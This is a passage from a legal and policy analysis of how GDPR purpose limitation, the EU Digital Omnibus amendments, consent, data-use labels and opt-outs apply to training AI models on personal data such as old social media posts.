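The Cologne ruling did not settle whether Meta's use was compatible. Meta did not rely on Article 6(4), and the consumer organisation did not focus on purpose limitation, which the court mentioned only in passing, along with accuracy and transparency. The court remarked that a developer can often still comply with such requirements while operating the AI. That may be true of accuracy, but it is hard to see how a developer could still comply with a limit on reuse once the data has been reused. The EDPB chose not to examine compatibility in its opinion.

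This matters most for old posts. The court found that people who posted before June 2024 could not have expected the training, and that the training went well beyond improving the service. Both findings weigh against compatibility. In the balancing test, the right to object and the strength of Meta's own interest could offset them. In the compatibility test, safeguards still count, but commercial interest is not one of the five factors. If training on the archive is incompatible, Meta would have needed consent or a law that permitted it. A court that heard this argument could reasonably decide differently about the sister's post than the Cologne court did about similar posts.

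Purpose limitation also ties the company to the interest it relied on in the balancing test. If Meta justifies training by describing an assistant for its own users and then publishes the model for anyone to adapt, its assessment covers only the first use. Each use needs a stated purpose and an assessment. The same applies when a company changes the wording of its terms. In October 2026 Meta changed its terms for business accounts so that it could use content from websites connected to them to develop, improve and train its products. After protests it removed the word "train" and limited the uses to advertising and business products, as Cole reports, but the remaining terms are still broad. Where such content includes personal data, a regulator would have to decide whether "develop" and "improve" include training. The CNIL considers "development and improvement of an AI system" too vague,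 which suggests that Meta could not rely on those words alone.

Purpose limitation adds less protection when a company scrapes its training data. Protection then comes almost entirely from the balancing test and from regulators willing to check how the company carried it out.

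## Laws that would exempt AI training from the limit

EU legislators are now rewriting the rules that the Cologne court had to interpret. In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and several other digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports a promised saving of €5 billion by 2029 from the whole package.

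According to *Daten-Omnibus*, a German explainer (Cornelißen, 2026), the part of the package that delays deadlines in the AI Act took effect in July 2026. The part that would change the GDPR still needs approval from the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments. This second part includes a clause on the legal basis for AI, an exception for sensitive data that end up in datasets by accident, and two clauses on research. It also touches on which data count as personal. That may matter more than the rest, because purpose limitation applies only to personal data.

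### How member states rejected Article 88c and revived it

The Commission's Article 88c would have confirmed that a company may rely on legitimate interest "where appropriate" to develop or operate an AI system, unless another law explicitly requires consent or people's rights override the company's interest. The company would also have had to limit the data when choosing its sources, guard against disclosing data the model retained, and give people an "unconditional right to object". Under the present Article 21, a company can reject an objection if it has compelling grounds. The law firm William Fry's guide *EU Digital Omnibus Key GDPR Proposals* (2025) concluded that companies would still have to document the three-step test.

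In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, published a joint opinion on the proposal. They considered Article 88c unnecessary because the EDPB had accepted in 2024 that legitimate interest can be a legal basis for AI training. They objected more strongly to the Commission's new definition of personal data. Wiewiórowski said it "would significantly narrow the concept", according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

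Many governments at first opposed adding clauses written for AI to the GDPR. The Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026) records Latvia's objection that such clauses would undermine the GDPR's technological neutrality, meaning that the same rules apply whatever tool a company uses. In their draft of 15 April, the member states explicitly opposed Article 88c, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*.

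In the next draft, of 21 May, the drafters seem to have removed the article on legitimate interest and put a similar statement in the preamble, which guides courts but creates no rule of its own. This probably explains why reports on the draft differ. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) lists the legitimate interest clause among the deleted reforms, while Tar and Newman (2026), in *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says*, report new wording that would let AI developers rely on that basis. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from 22 June, has a similar statement in its preamble. Denmark complained that with Article 88c gone it was difficult to see "any real simplification" for AI (Council of the EU, *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise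 text*, 2026).

Governments were due to settle their position in late June, but Germany and seven other states asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a bulletin from the Czech industry association AAVIT. Ireland then took over the Council presidency, and its draft brought the article back. In October, Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) reported that Spain wanted companies to still have to justify using real data, and that Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia still objected on grounds of neutrality. Poland, Czechia, Sweden, Denmark and, most strongly, Germany were pressing for further changes to the GDPR. On 21 October the member states agreed on their position, in which the article is numbered 88bis.

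Accounts of Germany's vote conflict. noyb's *AI* (2026) reports that the text passed with Germany's support, while *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* reports that Germany voted against it with Austria and Estonia. The second account is more specific and fits Germany's known complaints about cookie rules, the protection of trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment. None of those complaints is about AI training, and Germany had even proposed exempting some companies, charities and individuals from the GDPR entirely. Germany may well have supported the AI clause but voted against the package, which would explain both accounts.

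### What Article 88bis would change

noyb reads Article 88bis as a blanket permission. On its reading, processing "in the context of AI" would automatically be lawful, so companies could use chats and posts from decades ago, including data about people who were never their customers. Max Schrems said this would cover "any project that involves some 'AI' component". noyb also dismisses the safeguards in the text, because they refer to Articles 21 and 24 of the GDPR, which companies already have to obey.

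Cornelißen reads the article more narrowly, as allowing processing for AI on the basis of legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f), which includes the balancing test.

The narrower reading fits the wording better. Legislators who wanted to make AI training lawful automatically could have created a new legal basis with no balancing test. The UK created such a basis in 2025 for a short list of purposes, such as preventing crime and responding to emergencies, but the list does not include AI training.

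noyb's warning is more convincing as a prediction about courts. The Cologne court relied on the general aims of the AI Act when it weighed Meta's interest. Article 88bis would be far more direct evidence of what legislators wanted, and a judge with a close case could easily treat it as a reason to favour the developer.

The Commission's version made the right to object unconditional, whereas the member states' version refers to Article 21, so a company could again reject an objection. However, Cornelißen reports that the safeguards and the right to object would apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. At present the general right covers only processing based on legitimate interest or a public task. If Cornelißen is right, someone whose chats a company trains on under a contract would gain a right to object, and noyb is wrong to say that the reference to Article 21 adds nothing.

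None of this removes the compatibility test, because Article 88bis concerns the legal basis and purpose limitation is a separate duty. The June preamble stated that relying on legitimate interest for AI leaves the GDPR's other provisions unaffected. The network would therefore still have to show that training a chatbot is compatible with its purposes in 2014. Article 6(4) exempts reuse that rests on certain laws, and the network might argue that Article 88bis is one of them. But the exemption is for laws that are necessary and proportionate to protect public objectives such as security, and a clause confirming that companies may use an existing legal basis does not authorise any particular reuse. Legislators could settle the point by adding a sentence that Article 6(4) still applies.

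Scrapers would gain the most from Article 88bis because the balancing test is almost the only thing that restrains them, so even a small change to it would matter.

### Research that skips the compatibility test

The research clauses go further than Article 88bis because they would remove the compatibility test for a category of reuse. The new Article 5(1)(b) would make reuse for research, statistics or public-interest archiving compatible "independent of the conditions of Article 6(4)", which are the five factors of that test.

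This would change little for work that everyone recognises as research, because the EDPB already reads the present rule this way in its draft guidelines. The danger is that other work might also count as research and so escape the test.

The Commission proposed a loose definition of scientific research. It covered "any research which can also support innovation", including technological development, as long as the work added to knowledge or applied existing knowledge in new ways. The research also had to be intended to contribute to society's knowledge and wellbeing and meet ethical standards, but it could pursue a commercial interest. The developer of a commercial chatbot could plausibly have argued that its work qualified, since it applies known methods in new ways and could be presented as benefiting society.

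Member states resisted, and their first draft appeared to drop the definition. EDRi welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The June draft brought back a stricter definition, which requires researchers to work autonomously and independently, follow the methods of their field, and produce verifiable and transparent results. A secretive company would struggle to meet the last condition, as it would under the CNIL's tests. But the preamble allows private companies to do research, use the results commercially, and limit publication to protect trade secrets. The controller first decides for itself whether its project qualifies, so a regulator might not examine the claim until training has finished.

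The same draft would relax the duty to tell people when their data is reused for research. A controller that reuses its own data could publish a general notice if contacting each person were impossible or took disproportionate effort. The preamble refers in particular to controllers that did not anticipate the research when they collected the data and so may not have contact details. This is practical for an old medical archive but odd for purpose limitation, because people most need an explanation when nobody could have foreseen the new use.

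The favoured treatment also covers "statistical purposes". A developer could argue that pretraining is statistics, since it adjusts a model to estimate the probability of each next word. The GDPR's preamble blocks most of this argument because it requires the result of statistical processing to be aggregate data rather than personal data, and bars anyone from using it for decisions about a particular person. A model that can repeat personal data, such as the story of the brother's illness, does not meet the first condition.

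### Sensitive data left in by accident

The ban on processing special category data in Article 9 causes developers more trouble than the choice of legal basis. The Commission proposed an exception for AI, and member states kept a narrower version. According to an April note from the Council of the EU, the exception should cover only "incidental and residual" processing, in line with the joint opinion. This means the processing of sensitive data that the developer did not intend to process and that remain despite its efforts to keep them out.

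Under the June draft the developer would have to act in this order:

1. It takes effective measures to avoid collecting sensitive data, such as filtering them out at the collection stage.
2. If it later finds such data in the dataset or the model, it erases them without undue delay.
3. If erasure is technically impossible or would take manifestly disproportionate effort, for example because the developer would have to rebuild the model, it prevents the data from influencing outputs or reaching third parties.

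The exception would not cover sensitive data that the developer needs for its purpose. It also would not cover data that people type into a finished system, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*.

Suppose the network filters out health posts before training, but the filter misses the sister's. Under the exception, the network has not broken Article 9 by including it. If the brother later complains, the network has to delete the post from the dataset and, if the model has memorised it, stop the model from repeating it. This would protect him less than a literal reading of the present ban, but more than the Cologne court's approach, because the network would have to filter without being asked.

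The June draft does not set a rate that the filter must meet, so regulators would have to decide when posts that predictably get through are still "incidental". A filter that caught 95% of a million health posts would still leave 50,000 in the dataset, and the developer would know in advance to expect roughly that many.

According to Agence Europe, the May draft also required developers to protect data they could not erase "against any further processing or any processing for other purposes", which is a small purpose limit inside the exception. This requirement is unworkable if taken literally, because storing or running a model that retains personal data is itself processing. Regulators would have to read it as a ban on extracting or reusing the data.

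### Data that stop being personal

The Commission's most disputed change would have amended the definition of personal data so that information would not be personal for an organisation with no reasonable means of identifying the person. Member states kept the existing definition, but Cornelißen shows that part of the idea returns in a new Article 25a on pseudonymisation. Data with the names replaced would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people. The data would become personal again if the recipient passed them to someone who can. A company processing data on another's behalf would still be subject to the GDPR.

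This could take some training data outside purpose limitation. If the network replaced names with codes and sold the posts to an AI company that could not identify anyone, the company would not need a stated purpose, a legal basis or a compatibility test. The network would still need all three for the sale.

But replacing names works better for tables than for stories. The sister's friends would still recognise her brother from the post. If the post is still online, anyone could paste a sentence into a search engine and probably find her name. Most social media text should therefore remain personal data, if regulators take these simple ways of identifying people seriously. The member states want the EDPB to explain which techniques are good enough.

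### The case for the reform

Supporters of the reform mainly argue that it would increase legal certainty. Noerr's *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line*, a law firm's commentary, welcomes Article 88c in principle as a way to reduce doubt about the legal basis for training. Doubt remains because other courts need not follow the Cologne ruling. Meta had the resources for a year of talks with its regulator and a lawsuit. A start-up with the same plan might give up or train its model outside Europe, so a clear rule would help small companies most. Supporters can also point out that the clause would allow little beyond what the EDPB already accepts.

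The other argument is economic. Thomas Byrne, Ireland's minister for European affairs, said the member states' position would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation", according to White. Aura Salla, a conservative who is one of the Parliament's two negotiators, believes that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. She would also bring European data into trade talks with the United States, so that American companies at least have to pay for it. In its preamble, the Commission also mentioned benefits to the people in the data, since a developer may need personal data to detect and remove discrimination.

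Some supporters think the member states conceded too much during the spring. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish business federation, complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Omnibus had taken a step in entirely the wrong direction.

noyb gives the opposite economic forecast. Most European companies have neither the data nor the capital of their American rivals, so it expects large American and Chinese companies to gain most. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat and the Parliament's other negotiator, said she could not imagine Europe becoming more competitive by hollowing out data protection. Neither side has produced much evidence. noyb points out that the Commission used a fast-track procedure and made no assessment of the effect on fundamental rights.

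Article 88bis would add less legal certainty than its supporters hope. Companies already know that they may invoke legitimate interest, but they do not know which safeguards will be enough, and the article does not specify them. A published list of safeguards, with a presumption that any company following it passes the test, would give developers more certainty. It would also protect the brother better if it included filtering health stories. The sensitive-data exception is easier to defend on grounds of legal certainty, because it addresses a real conflict between the law and nearly all current training.

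Kaljurand and Salla are now working through more than 1,500 amendments from other members, according to Ströbele Romero, and the Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027. Negotiations between the Parliament, the member states and the Commission can start only after that, so the EU will miss the end-of-2026 target that national leaders set in March. The outcome is hard to predict. In June the civil rights network Liberties saw the member states as defenders of the GDPR and thought the Parliament might be more willing to weaken it. But the member states revived the AI article in October, so the article's opponents now have to rely on the Parliament.

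### Britain, Japan and South Korea

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 kept the compatibility test and added a list of uses that pass it automatically, such as detecting crime and protecting vulnerable people. AI training is not on the list. Ministers can add to it by regulation, with Parliament's approval, but only to protect certain public objectives. Because these include important economic interests, a future government could try to add AI training without a new Act.

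British developers gain more from the Act's definition of scientific research, which covers "any research that can reasonably be described as scientific", whether or not it is commercial. This is much looser than the member states' June draft, which requires research to be independent and its results verifiable. A company that develops a new training method in Britain has a fair chance of meeting the Act's definition and so benefiting from the research presumption.

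In April 2026, Japan's cabinet approved a bill with an exemption for statistics. Japanese law generally requires consent before a company passes personal data to someone else or collects sensitive information. The bill proposed to drop both requirements if the recipient used the data only to produce statistics, which the government takes to include some AI development. The companies involved would have to publish details of the arrangement and agree in writing to the restriction. The purpose limit would apply to what the recipient does with the data, whatever the reason for collecting them. This safeguard resembles the functional separation that the Working Party recommended for big data, and memorisation weakens it in the same way.

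Members of South Korea's National Assembly proposed bills in 2025 that would let a company reuse lawfully collected personal data for AI development if anonymised or pseudonymised data would not be enough. The Personal Information Protection Commission would first have to review and approve the plan. In the EU, the company makes the first judgment about its own reuse, and a regulator may never review it. Under the Korean proposal, the network would have to explain beforehand why it needed posts like the sister's, and the regulator could require it to filter them out as a condition of approval. Prior review would be slow and expensive if every developer needed it, so it would suit a few large archives better than thousands of small projects.

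## Consent clauses and whether their limits travel with the data

A company with valid consent needs none of these exemptions, because consent replaces the compatibility test and, if explicit, lifts the ban on processing health data. People can also limit their consent, for instance to medical research. Such a limit protects them only if they had a fair chance to refuse and everyone who later holds the data knows about the limit and follows it.

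### What makes consent valid

Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, as LexBlog (2020) summarised the rule when the EDPB updated its guidance.

Consent is freely given if the person could refuse without losing anything that doesn't depend on the data. According to the EDPB's draft research guidelines, a hospital may not make treatment conditional on agreeing to unrelated research, but it may ask for a single consent in a clinical trial, where the care and the research are combined. Researchers should not rely on consent at all if they doubt that participants such as prisoners, pupils or unemployed people feel able to refuse. Compensating participants for lost wages is normally fine, but a payment that is a significant part of someone's regular income could distort the choice.

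Specific consent lets a person agree to one purpose and refuse another. To be informed, they have to know at least who wants the data and why. Consent is unambiguous only if they do something to express it. According to Global Compliance News (2020), neither scrolling down a page nor accepting non-essential cookies as a condition of entering a website counts as consent under the EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020).

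People must be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. Withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful, but the controller has to stop processing the data. If it has no other legal basis for keeping the data, it must delete or anonymise them and confirm this to the person. This is feasible for a dataset but much harder for a model already trained on it.

A clause with a real purpose limit might state that a hospital may use a patient's chest scans to train software that detects lung disease, will ask again before any other use, and will not pass the scans on, and that the patient can withdraw by phone. A reader can tell that training a tool to price life insurance would breach this clause, but could not tell whether it would breach one that allowed the hospital to use scans "to improve our services".

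### A hospital form, a platform's terms and a chatbot setting

The EDPB describes a consent form for an imaginary network of university hospitals that want to make coded treatment records available for research. Each patient agrees to research in a listed range of medical disciplines. If the network adds a discipline, it tells the patients and asks whether they agree to it. An ethics committee has to approve every project. The hospitals collect new records for five years, and if a patient comes back after that, they ask for consent again.

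Meta's October 2026 terms for business accounts would have let it use content from connected websites to "provide, develop, improve, research, train, and maintain the integrity of" its products, as Cole (2026) reported in *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta’s New AI Training Terms. Now, They’re On Pause*. A business could not accept some of these six uses and reject others. Under the GDPR, accepting the terms would not be valid consent for the personal data on those websites, because consent must be specific. A restaurant that accepts Meta's terms also cannot consent for the customers named in its reviews. Meta would need another legal basis for that data.

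In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, began asking people on its consumer plans whether it could train models on their conversations, as it announced in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). Existing users saw a pop-up window and had until 8 October to decide. After that date they had to answer yes or no to keep using Claude. Anthropic keeps conversations for five years if the user agrees and for 30 days if the user refuses. Users can change their choice later in their settings, and a conversation they delete will not be used in future training.

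Anthropic's setting is better than Meta's clause because it asks a separate question and people can refuse without losing the service. Its purpose is still broad. Anthropic mentioned better detection of harmful content and better coding, analysis and reasoning, which covers most of what a language model does. The law firm Goldfarb's *Updates to Anthropic’s Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) described training as the default, which users had to opt out of. This matters legally because a choice the company made in advance is not an unambiguous act by the user. A company can avoid this problem by relying on legitimate interest and treating the setting as a way to object, but then it can't claim that its users consented.

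The hospital form gives patients the most control but requires the most work from the organisation. The network has to maintain a list of disciplines, review each project and find its patients again. A company with hundreds of millions of users could not easily submit every new project to an ethics committee.

### Why medical research may ask for broad consent

Medical researchers often cannot name their purpose when they collect data. A tumour sample from 2026 may help answer a question that nobody thinks of until 2035, when the patient may have moved or died. For this reason, Recital 33 of the GDPR lets people consent to "certain areas" of scientific research, provided the researchers follow recognised ethical standards. Researchers call this broad consent.

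The EDPB accepts consent that covers a field, such as medical research in oncology, or an expected result, such as better treatments through genetic research. "Scientific research" alone is too broad, because patients must be able to understand what they are agreeing to and researchers must be able to work out which data they need. Before each new project, the researchers must check that it falls within the agreed area and within what patients would reasonably expect. If it does not, they must ask for separate consent to that project, known as dynamic consent.

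The researchers also have to make up for the missing detail with safeguards. They should publish information about each project as it develops and offer something like a newsletter, so that people can decide whether to withdraw. Depending on the risks, they may need a time limit on the consent, an independent trustee who controls access to the data, or an oversight body that includes a representative of the participants.

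Critics can reasonably object that nobody gives informed consent to a project that doesn't exist yet. A patient who signs a form for oncology research can't know whether the data will be used ten years later for a drug trial or a cancer-detecting algorithm, and few people will read a newsletter for that long to find out. Supporters of broad consent argue that a committee reviews each proposal on patients' behalf and can refuse it. The protection therefore comes mostly from the review, and consent determines whom it covers.

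"Training AI models" is a far less specific purpose than oncology research and excludes almost nothing, although developers of general-purpose models could say that they face the same uncertainty. These developers also rarely have an outside body that can refuse a use. A hospital that trains a diagnostic model as part of a genuine study could use broad consent, including for health data. A company building a commercial chatbot could do so only if its work met the EDPB's tests for scientific research and it accepted the same kind of review.

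### When a company changes the terms afterwards

Companies can also try to loosen a limit after people have agreed to it. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, warned AI companies about this in a February blog post, *AI (and other) Companies* (2024). The post says that AI developers have strong incentives to train on their users' data but have often promised to protect it. It says that it may be unfair or deceptive for a company to start using people's data for AI training and tell them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms of service or privacy policy.

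The FTC cited two of its own cases. In 2004 it charged Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, with breaking a promise not to rent out customers' information without their consent. The company had rewritten its privacy policy and applied the new version to data collected under the old one. According to the FTC, the company neither contacted those customers nor pointed out the change on its website. In 2023 the agency brought a similar case against a genetic testing company that had widened the range of businesses it could share data with.

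The post is staff guidance, so it creates no new rule, and the agency's priorities have since changed. Slides from an April 2026 conference, Privacy + Security Academy's *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (2026), still list the warning among the FTC's AI guidance, but describe the agency as now concentrating on "AI washing", meaning exaggerated claims about AI products.

The warning covers quiet changes to the terms for old data, so a company that announces a change openly and applies it only to new data is probably safe. Anthropic did roughly this in 2025, when it notified users individually and applied its new terms only to new conversations and old ones that users resumed. Users who resumed an old conversation may not have realised that this brought it under the new terms.

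Meta's 2026 change was closer to what the FTC had described. Cole wrote that Meta had buried it in its commercial terms, although Meta did publish a starting date and the accounts belonged to businesses. Meta narrowed the wording after protests and postponed the change from 30 October to 20 November. In early November it paused the change and said that the existing terms remained in effect. Cole reports that by then a Norwegian court had granted a temporary injunction in a case backed by 180 media companies, and that Britain's competition authority had said it would investigate. Media companies with lawyers and a trade association did at least as much to force the pause as any individual user.

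American law protects people here only to the extent that a company has made promises. If the network's 2014 privacy policy had promised never to use posts for product development, the FTC could act when the network broke that promise. Under the GDPR, the purpose for which the network originally collected the posts limits later uses, even if the network never made a promise about them.

### Machine-readable codes for patients' consent

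A limit can also be lost because the people who receive the data don't know about it. Genetics researchers have done the most to prevent this. Their datasets often come from many hospitals, each with its own consent form, and a committee has to read the forms before it lets anyone use the data. Committees don't always interpret the same wording the same way. *The Data Use Ontology to streamline responsible access to human biomedical datasets* (Lawson, Cabili and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of forms that prohibit "commercial use". Some committees take this to exclude all companies, while others let companies in as long as the project is not commercial.

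The Data Use Ontology (DUO) replaces such wording with a shared set of codes. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, an international body that sets standards for sharing genetic data, approved it in 2019. DUO grew out of 19 "Consent Codes" that researchers had proposed three years earlier, according to *Getting your DUCs in a row*. By June 2021 it had 25 terms, divided into permissions and modifiers. Permissions give the general kind of research participants agreed to, such as any research, health research, or research on one disease. Modifiers add conditions, such as a requirement to collaborate with the original team or a ban on profit-making use.

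The codes follow the data through these steps:

1. The research team writes the consent form, ideally using clauses that already match the codes.
2. The archive attaches the codes to the dataset.
3. A researcher searches the archive for datasets whose codes allow the planned study.
4. The researcher describes the study in the same codes when applying for access.
5. Software compares the two sets of codes, and the committee decides.

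The comparison works because the permissions form a hierarchy. A melanoma study fits a dataset that allows melanoma research, all health research or any research at all, but not one that allows only diabetes research. *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management* describes DUOS, a system at the Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre in Massachusetts, that applies this logic and is designed to reproduce the decisions a human committee would make. Lawson and colleagues report that the codes could express about 96% of the consent terms in the datasets tested.

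Lawson and colleagues counted more than 200,000 datasets with DUO codes in February 2021, but 203,900 of them came from a single Japanese biobank network that counted every sample as its own dataset. The other custodians had about 2,500 between them, so the total overstates how widely archives had adopted the codes. Between April and October 2020, only 2.6% of the people who applied for one group of cancer datasets had found them with the search tool.

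The codes also omit some detail. Their designers kept the list short because a vocabulary that covered every possible condition would be unusable. Staff have to translate older consent forms into codes, and two people may translate the same sentence differently. For AI, the most relevant modifier is probably "no general methods use", which excludes projects that develop software or algorithms in general. A patient who objects specifically to AI training would need a narrower code.

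DUO does not enforce anything once a researcher has the files. It works because the data sit in archives that can refuse access, and because researchers who break the conditions could lose that access and damage their careers. No committee controls access to a web page, so attaching codes to scraped text would accomplish much less.

### Purpose labels inside Meta's systems

Meta has built software that tries to enforce purpose limits automatically. Its engineers first combined checks at individual points with records of where data had come from and gone. According to Meta (2024), this required them to audit many separate files and tables, which was too much work at the company's scale. They replaced this approach with Policy Zones, which use a computer security technique called information flow control. Information flow control regulates what programs do with data after opening it, whereas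 ordinary access control regulates only who can open it.

Suppose the network had such a system and labelled the sister's post "hosting and advertising only". A program that read the post would take on that label and could then write its results only to places with a compatible label. If an engineer tried to copy the post into a chatbot's training dataset, the system would block the transfer or report it, even if the engineer was allowed to see the post.

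Meta uses labels both in the code that first collects data and in the warehouses where it later processes it in bulk, according to *Policy Zones*, a talk by one of its engineers (Waye, 2025). Meta (2025) reported that by 2025 it was using the system at scale for bulk processing across its apps. Both accounts come from Meta and describe the design in much more detail than the results. In June 2025, a colleague of Waye's gave a talk subtitled *What We Tried That Didn't Work* (Marsala, 2025).

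Waye lists several difficulties, two of which matter especially for training. One is "label creep". If a system labels a whole table because one column is restricted, everything made from that table becomes restricted too, and eventually hardly anything is usable. The other is reclassification, which means deciding that a result no longer needs the label of its source data. For example, a monthly count of users could reasonably lose the labels of the individual accounts.

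A language model is trained on billions of items, so under a strict system it would inherit every restriction on any of them, and nobody could use it. Engineers would have to remove the restricted items before training or declare the finished model free of their restrictions. The second option requires a legal judgment about whether the model still contains personal data, which software can't make.

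Policy Zones also enforce only the purposes that Meta chooses. If Meta decides that its terms allow training on public posts, its engineers can label the posts to permit it, and the system will allow that use. This kind of tool is therefore most useful against accidents and carelessness, which are a real problem in a company that size, but it does little to protect users from the company's own decisions.

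### What happens when data leave

Neither kind of label helps if a company hands data to someone else without conditions. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million user photos, with location and other data, to an outside company that had asked for them and in which OkCupid's founders had invested. The site's privacy policy had promised not to share personal information except in ways it listed, or after giving users a chance to opt out. The FTC alleged that the transfer fitted none of the exceptions and that OkCupid placed no formal or contractual limits on what the recipient could do with the data.

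The recipient was Clarifai, which builds facial recognition software and trained models on the photos. Its founder had written that OkCupid "must have a HUGE amount of awesome data", as The Next Web reported in *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). OkCupid and its parent company settled with the FTC in March 2026 and agreed not to misrepresent how they use data. They paid no fine because the FTC could not impose one for this kind of violation. Clarifai faced no accusation of wrongdoing. It told the agency in April that it had deleted the photos, and told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models.

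The limit on the users' consent therefore bound only OkCupid. Nobody enforced it for twelve years, and by then the photos had long since been used. A contract with Clarifai would have been an easy improvement, since Clarifai would at least have known what the users had agreed to.

Openly published datasets have licences that are meant to keep limits on use attached to the data. A licence can permit research and forbid commercial use, for example, and anyone who copies the dataset is supposed to copy the licence as well. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), an audit by legal and machine learning experts, shows how much work it takes to recover those conditions later. Its team examined 44 popular collections of fine-tuning data, containing 1,858 datasets, and traced where each dataset came from and which licence its creators had chosen. People annotated the datasets with some help from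 software, and a developer in a hurry is unlikely to repeat that work.

Conditions may get lost when datasets are merged into collections. The collections in the audit contained about 42 datasets each on average, so a developer who downloads one takes on dozens of sets of conditions, some from datasets that other people had already copied and merged. Whoever uploads the result may record only one licence, or none. The audit also found that AI developers increasingly use software licences, which cover little that is specific to data. The audit team published a tool that summarises each dataset's sources and conditions, which would help if the people who merge datasets used it.

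The audit examined how datasets are documented, so it does not show how many developers broke a licence. The experts chose popular datasets, and obscure ones may be better or worse documented. A licence records the wishes of the dataset's maker, who may never have asked the people the data describes. Licences are short, public and familiar to engineers, yet tracing them took a team of experts. Conditions set by patients or users are unlikely to be easier to trace, because dataset makers rarely write them down.

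Scraped pages can lack limits on use from the start, because users who don't realise that scrapers can reach their posts never state conditions that a licence could include.

### Where consent can work

Consent works best where the organisation knows the people and stays in touch with them. The EDPB recommends dynamic consent for long research projects with regular contact, because researchers can ask again when their plans change and participants can change their minds. A patient registry and a group of volunteers who record their voices for a speech recogniser both fit this description. The data in these projects are mostly about the people who supply them. The data also stay in one archive, where codes or access rules can protect them.

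The number of people matters less than it might seem, since a large network can ask everyone who logs in for consent. It is harder to offer them a purpose narrow enough to understand and then keep to it for years while the data move between teams and products. With a small group, someone can also check each contribution by hand for information about other people, which is impossible for millions of accounts.

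Chatbot users are an intermediate case because the company can ask them for consent, but their conversations often include information about other people. Someone who asks Claude how to help a depressed brother can switch training on or off, but the setting records only that person's choice. Anthropic says it uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. It also has a separate privacy policy for people who do not use its products, which it renamed the "Non-User Privacy Policy" in September 2025, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. The brother can read this policy if he looks for it, but it is not a request for his consent.

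Consent is rarely workable for scraped text, because developers usually cannot contact the writers, and every contributor to a page would have to agree. Developers could license text from publishers or platforms, but the license would give them only the publisher's or platform's permission. To claim the writers' consent, they would still need each writer to agree specifically to that use.

### Asking about the post from 2014

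When the sister joined the network, she accepted terms that did not mention AI training, so she has not consented to it. The network could ask her now. A fair request would name the chatbot, describe what it does, state whether other companies will receive the data or the model, and let her refuse without losing her account. It could also let her allow training on her holiday photos but not on her posts about family.

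If she says yes, her consent covers only her own data. The network would need explicit consent from her brother for his, and it may not know his name. It could ask her to pass on the request, but she would then have to raise it with him, and he may not know that she wrote about him. Depression does not usually take away someone's ability to consent. The EDPB notes that being a patient does not by itself do so, but that researchers should not rely on consent from someone whose condition severely affects their capacity. The network could not judge capacity from a twelve-year-old post.

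The network also cannot rely on the exception for information that people have made public themselves. The EDPB asks researchers who use this exception to check the platform's settings for an active choice to publish, and here, if anyone made that choice, it was the sister.

Suppose a user lets a social network train AI on a story he posted, on condition that only the network's own chatbot learns from it. The network could label the post and keep it out of its other projects. But if the page is public, a scraper would copy the words without the label. If the network sold the dataset, the condition would limit the buyer's use only if the contract repeated it and the buyer complied. The network can honour his condition more reliably by taking the post off the public web and leaving it out of every dataset it sells.

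## Opt-outs and objections at scale

A company that trains on the basis of legitimate interest does not need consent, so objecting is the only say most people have. The GDPR gives each person this right individually. A social network has to make it work for hundreds of millions of users, many of whom never read its notices, and a scraper has to make it work for people it usually can't contact.

### What Article 21 requires

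A person can object under Article 21 GDPR at any time but has to give reasons, and the company has to prove compelling grounds to refuse. While the company decides, the person can require it to do nothing with the data except store them. If the objection succeeds, the person can have the data erased. The company normally has a month to answer.

The right to object to direct marketing is stronger than the right to object to AI training, because people need no reason and the company must always comply. An AI opt-out works this way only if the company chooses to accept every objection, which the EDPB suggested as a safeguard. Many people probably expect all AI opt-outs to work like unsubscribing from a newsletter.

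A company must tell people about their right to object no later than its first communication with them, and must present it clearly and separately from other information. A sentence in the middle of a long privacy policy is not enough. Article 21 of the GDPR allows people to object to online services by automated means, so a browser could in principle send an objection to every site its user visits.

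### From a form to the next training run

For data that a company holds from its own users, an opt-out usually works like this:

1. The company tells users about the training by email or in its app, and links to a form or a setting.
2. The user submits the form or changes the setting.
3. The company matches the request to an account.
4. When engineers next build a training dataset, a filter leaves out everything from the accounts on the list.

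If the sister objects, the network can easily filter out her posts, because it knows which account wrote each one. The filter would drop her 2014 post along with her holiday photos.

A company that scrapes the web has no accounts to match requests to, just text, page addresses and perhaps names. If Anna Schmidt writes to an AI company, it has to work out which of the thousands of pages mentioning an Anna Schmidt are about her, and she may have to send it more personal data to help. The GDPR lets a company refuse a request if it can show that it cannot identify the person. An objection to a scraper is therefore most useful when the person can list the pages, which assumes that they know where they appear.

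### What an objection does not reach

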